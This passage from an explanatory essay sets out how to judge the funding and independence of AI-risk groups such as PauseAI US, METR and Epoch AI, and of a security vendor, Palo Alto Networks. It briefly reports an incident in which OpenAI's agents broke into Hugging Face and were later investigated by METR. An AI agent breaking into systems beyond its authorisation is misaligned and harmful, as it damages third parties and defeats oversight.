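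The foundation raises money from donations, grants and a small merchandise store, and doesn't pay its board. Its first financial year ran from February 2024 to December 2025, and the foundation promised a report within six months of that period ending. Someone who donated in the first month might have waited more than two years to see any accounts. A long first financial year is not unusual for a new organisation, but it leaves readers with little to check while the group is becoming known.

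Grantable's page on PauseAI US, *Pauseai Us*, is compiled from tax filings and lists one funder, Manifold for Charity, which gave $100,000 in 2024. The group may have other donors, because the page shows only gifts that grantmakers report on their tax returns, and individual supporters don't file returns about their gifts. Manifold for Charity also passes on other people's money through a website called Manifund, so the tax record doesn't show who originally gave the $100,000.

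PauseAI asks people to protest, donate and contact politicians. If they win a pause, frontier developers and their shareholders lose money, although a company that had fallen behind might welcome one. PauseAI also has a store, but that hardly makes it a vendor, since people presumably buy its merchandise to support the cause.

Step five can't show much about PauseAI US, because its donors presumably want a pause and it has little reason to oppose them. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the group, accused Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A group trying to please Coefficient is unlikely to say that, but Elmore wanted the money, so her accusation is poor evidence about Coefficient itself.

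The sixth step gives different results for different PauseAI claims. The 2024 survey of AI researchers supports PauseAI's view that extinction is a serious possibility, but it doesn't show that a pause would work. PauseAI's claims about its own success are weaker. A PauseAI US fundraising page credits supporters with 500 calls towards "successfully preventing AI regulation preemption". If this refers to the ten-year freeze, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1, the calls probably didn't decide the outcome.

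### A research nonprofit: METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

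Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a summary of METR's tax data, shows revenue of $13.6 million and expenses of $8.2 million. METR names many of its donors, including foundations and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists a $548,000 grant from the fund's 2025 round and gives Jaan Tallinn as the source.

An early investor in Anthropic helps pay for research on Anthropic and its rivals. He might conceivably prefer gentle reports on Anthropic and harsh ones on OpenAI, though nobody has produced evidence that he has tried to influence any. The grant is also only about 4% of METR's revenue, if the two figures cover similar periods.

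TNW worries more about the whole field. Redwood received $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving, which still relies mostly on a Facebook fortune. But much of the next wave of donations will come from people who own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. TNW points out that if those shares fell sharply, the money for scrutinising AI companies would shrink too. This could happen even if no donor tried to change a report.

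In March, METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and people it worked with on major risk decisions. It now also refuses gifts from any employee of a frontier developer. But it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies. American charities leave donated services out of the income on their tax returns, so a reader probably couldn't learn what this access is worth. A company that disliked METR's findings could withdraw it, which seems a more direct pressure than anything Tallinn could do with a 4% grant.

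METR publishes its research for governments, companies and the public, and asks for donations to pay for it. Public concern helps it raise money, and companies gain credibility when it reviews them. The AI Security Institute is one of METR's funders, which makes it an awkward choice to check METR's findings, though it would otherwise be an obvious one. OpenAI's acknowledgement of the break-in is a better check on the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI had every reason to wish it hadn't happened.

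Epoch AI, whose analysis of Mythos supported much of Anthropic's warning, is closer to a vendor. It does paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and did a small project for Anthropic in 2024. It charges at least as much as industry consultants and invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. About 96% of the donations for which Epoch AI lists an amount came from Coefficient Giving, which Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls "a favorite of Anthropic executives". Epoch AI doesn't lobby or recommend policies. It discloses all these ties, so a sceptic can judge it more easily than a group with simpler finances that publishes nothing.

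### A security firm: Palo Alto Networks

Palo Alto Networks, the Glasswing partner that reported a year's worth of AI trial attacks in under three weeks, made $9.2 billion in revenue from selling security products and services in the year to July 2025. The company is publicly traded, so its annual reports are on EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's free database.

The warning can help sell products without mentioning them. A manager who reads that AI can attack this quickly will think about buying better defences, and Palo Alto Networks sells them. Another security firm, FireEye, openly acknowledged this kind of interest before its share sale in 2013, when it warned investors that its business could suffer if attacks declined, or if customers merely thought they had.

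Step five needs a slight change for a vendor, because its funders are its customers and shareholders. A reader can check whether the vendor also recommends things that earn it nothing, such as installing free updates. This means reading the vendor's advice, because no public register records it.

Step six has two claims to check: that AI models have become fast and capable attackers, and that Palo Alto Networks' products stop such attacks. The AI Security Institute's results support the first but are not evidence for the second, for which a buyer would need independent product tests or the experience of existing customers. Security companies can easily let good evidence of a threat substitute for evidence that their products work.

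### Degrees of independence

The table rates how independent each organisation is of the commercial interests of AI companies and of firms that sell protection from AI. The ratings are judgements and could change if an organisation gains a new funder or product.

| Organisation | Related product | Main source of pressure | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | None, apart from merchandise | Donors who want a pause | High |
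| METR | None, though it has one government contract | AI companies that provide free model access; donors with AI shares | Fairly high |
| Epoch AI | Paid research and evaluations | One dominant donor; AI companies that are clients | Moderate |
| Anthropic | The AI models it warns about | Shareholders and customers | Low |
| Palo Alto Networks | Protection against the threat | Shareholders and customers | Very low |

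A high rating doesn't make an organisation more likely to be right. PauseAI has almost no commercial reason to exaggerate, but it might do so out of conviction. Few people would choose it over METR to measure what a model can do. Palo Alto Networks has the strongest motive to frighten people, but it has engineers who see real attacks.

The rating can also differ from one claim to another. Anthropic had a commercial interest in persuading people that Mythos was powerful, but much less in admitting that its safety techniques were becoming less reliable. Someone who distrusts every statement from a company equally will dismiss its most useful admissions.

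### Errors in judging independence

A donation doesn't prove that the donor controls the group, though people often treat it as proof. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, received a very large gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who became rich from cryptocurrency. According to the institute's *Finances*, the gift was unconditional, partly serves as an endowment and gave him no role in decisions. He can't threaten to take it back, and hardly anyone else could pressure the institute by withholding money, because in 2024 it spent about $17 million and raised only $85,000 from individual and new donors.

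Tallinn has more influence at the institute because he sits on its board as well as donating, which the institute acknowledges. Evidence of control would include a board seat, a right to approve statements or a grant that the donor can decline to renew. The size of a gift matters mainly when the group couldn't operate without another.

Headlines can lead readers to confuse an advocacy group with its donor. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that a committee linked to Public First Action was spending $450,000 to help Alex Bores. "Anthropic-backed" was accurate, but readers could easily have thought that Anthropic had paid for the advertisements or chosen the candidate, although the company had barred the use of its gift in elections.

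Nonprofit status is weak evidence of independence. A nonprofit has no owners who can take its profits, but its purpose may still be to help an industry. Trade associations are nonprofits, and so is Build American AI, which campaigns for the rules that AI investors want. The OpenAI Foundation is also a nonprofit, and most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares.

Many people also check only the organisations they already dislike. A critic of Anthropic may find its $2.11 million in lobbying suspicious but never look up Nvidia, which reported slightly more and whose chief executive says he has never worried about AI. Campaigners do this too. According to Infobae, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, said "all the money" in AI companies' lobbying was on the side of no regulation. But some of that money comes from Anthropic, which supports some regulation.

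One remedy is to decide in advance what counts as a problem, then apply the same standard to an organisation one agrees with. For example, someone who thinks Tallinn's money disqualifies METR should also ask who pays the experts who consider AI harmless. If both sides fail, the standard is probably too strict to be useful.

### What an honest campaign can publish

A campaign can make its identity and funding much quicker to check. It can put its registered name and registration number on its website and in every email, which OpenAI's child-safety coalition apparently didn't do. It can list donors with amounts and dates, and update the list every few months instead of waiting for a tax return. Epoch AI's list already included grants from October 2026 while many American nonprofits were still preparing their returns for 2025. If money came through an intermediary, the campaign can name the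 person who chose to give it.

Gifts other than cash, such as free computing, borrowed staff and office space, also belong in a campaign's financial disclosures, as do the shares that its leaders and board members hold in AI companies or security firms. If a donor has attached conditions, the campaign can publish the agreement. Anthropic announced that Public First Action couldn't spend the company's gift on elections, but outsiders would need both the agreement and the accounts to check how the two organizations separated the money.

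Some donors have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as the risk of harassment for supporting an unpopular cause. In 1958 the US Supreme Court let the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, withhold its members' names from the state of Alabama for a similar reason. A campaign with such donors could ask an outside auditor to confirm how much of its money came from AI companies, their employees and their investors. Public First Action could do this for the $60 million whose donors it hasn't named. Readers still wouldn't know who the donors were, but they would no longer have to rely on the group's word about the donors' ties to AI companies.

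The campaign should also state its main aim. If it is collecting signatures about chatbots and children because it hopes to prevent human extinction, it can tell parents that before they sign. It can link each factual claim to evidence from someone it doesn't pay, and disclose when the evidence comes from a funder or client.

The placement of a disclosure matters as much as its content. Few people will look for a funding page after reading an alarming email. Transformer disclosed its conflict of interest involving Coefficient Giving in brackets in the main text of its article, directly after mentioning the foundation, so readers didn't have to look for it.
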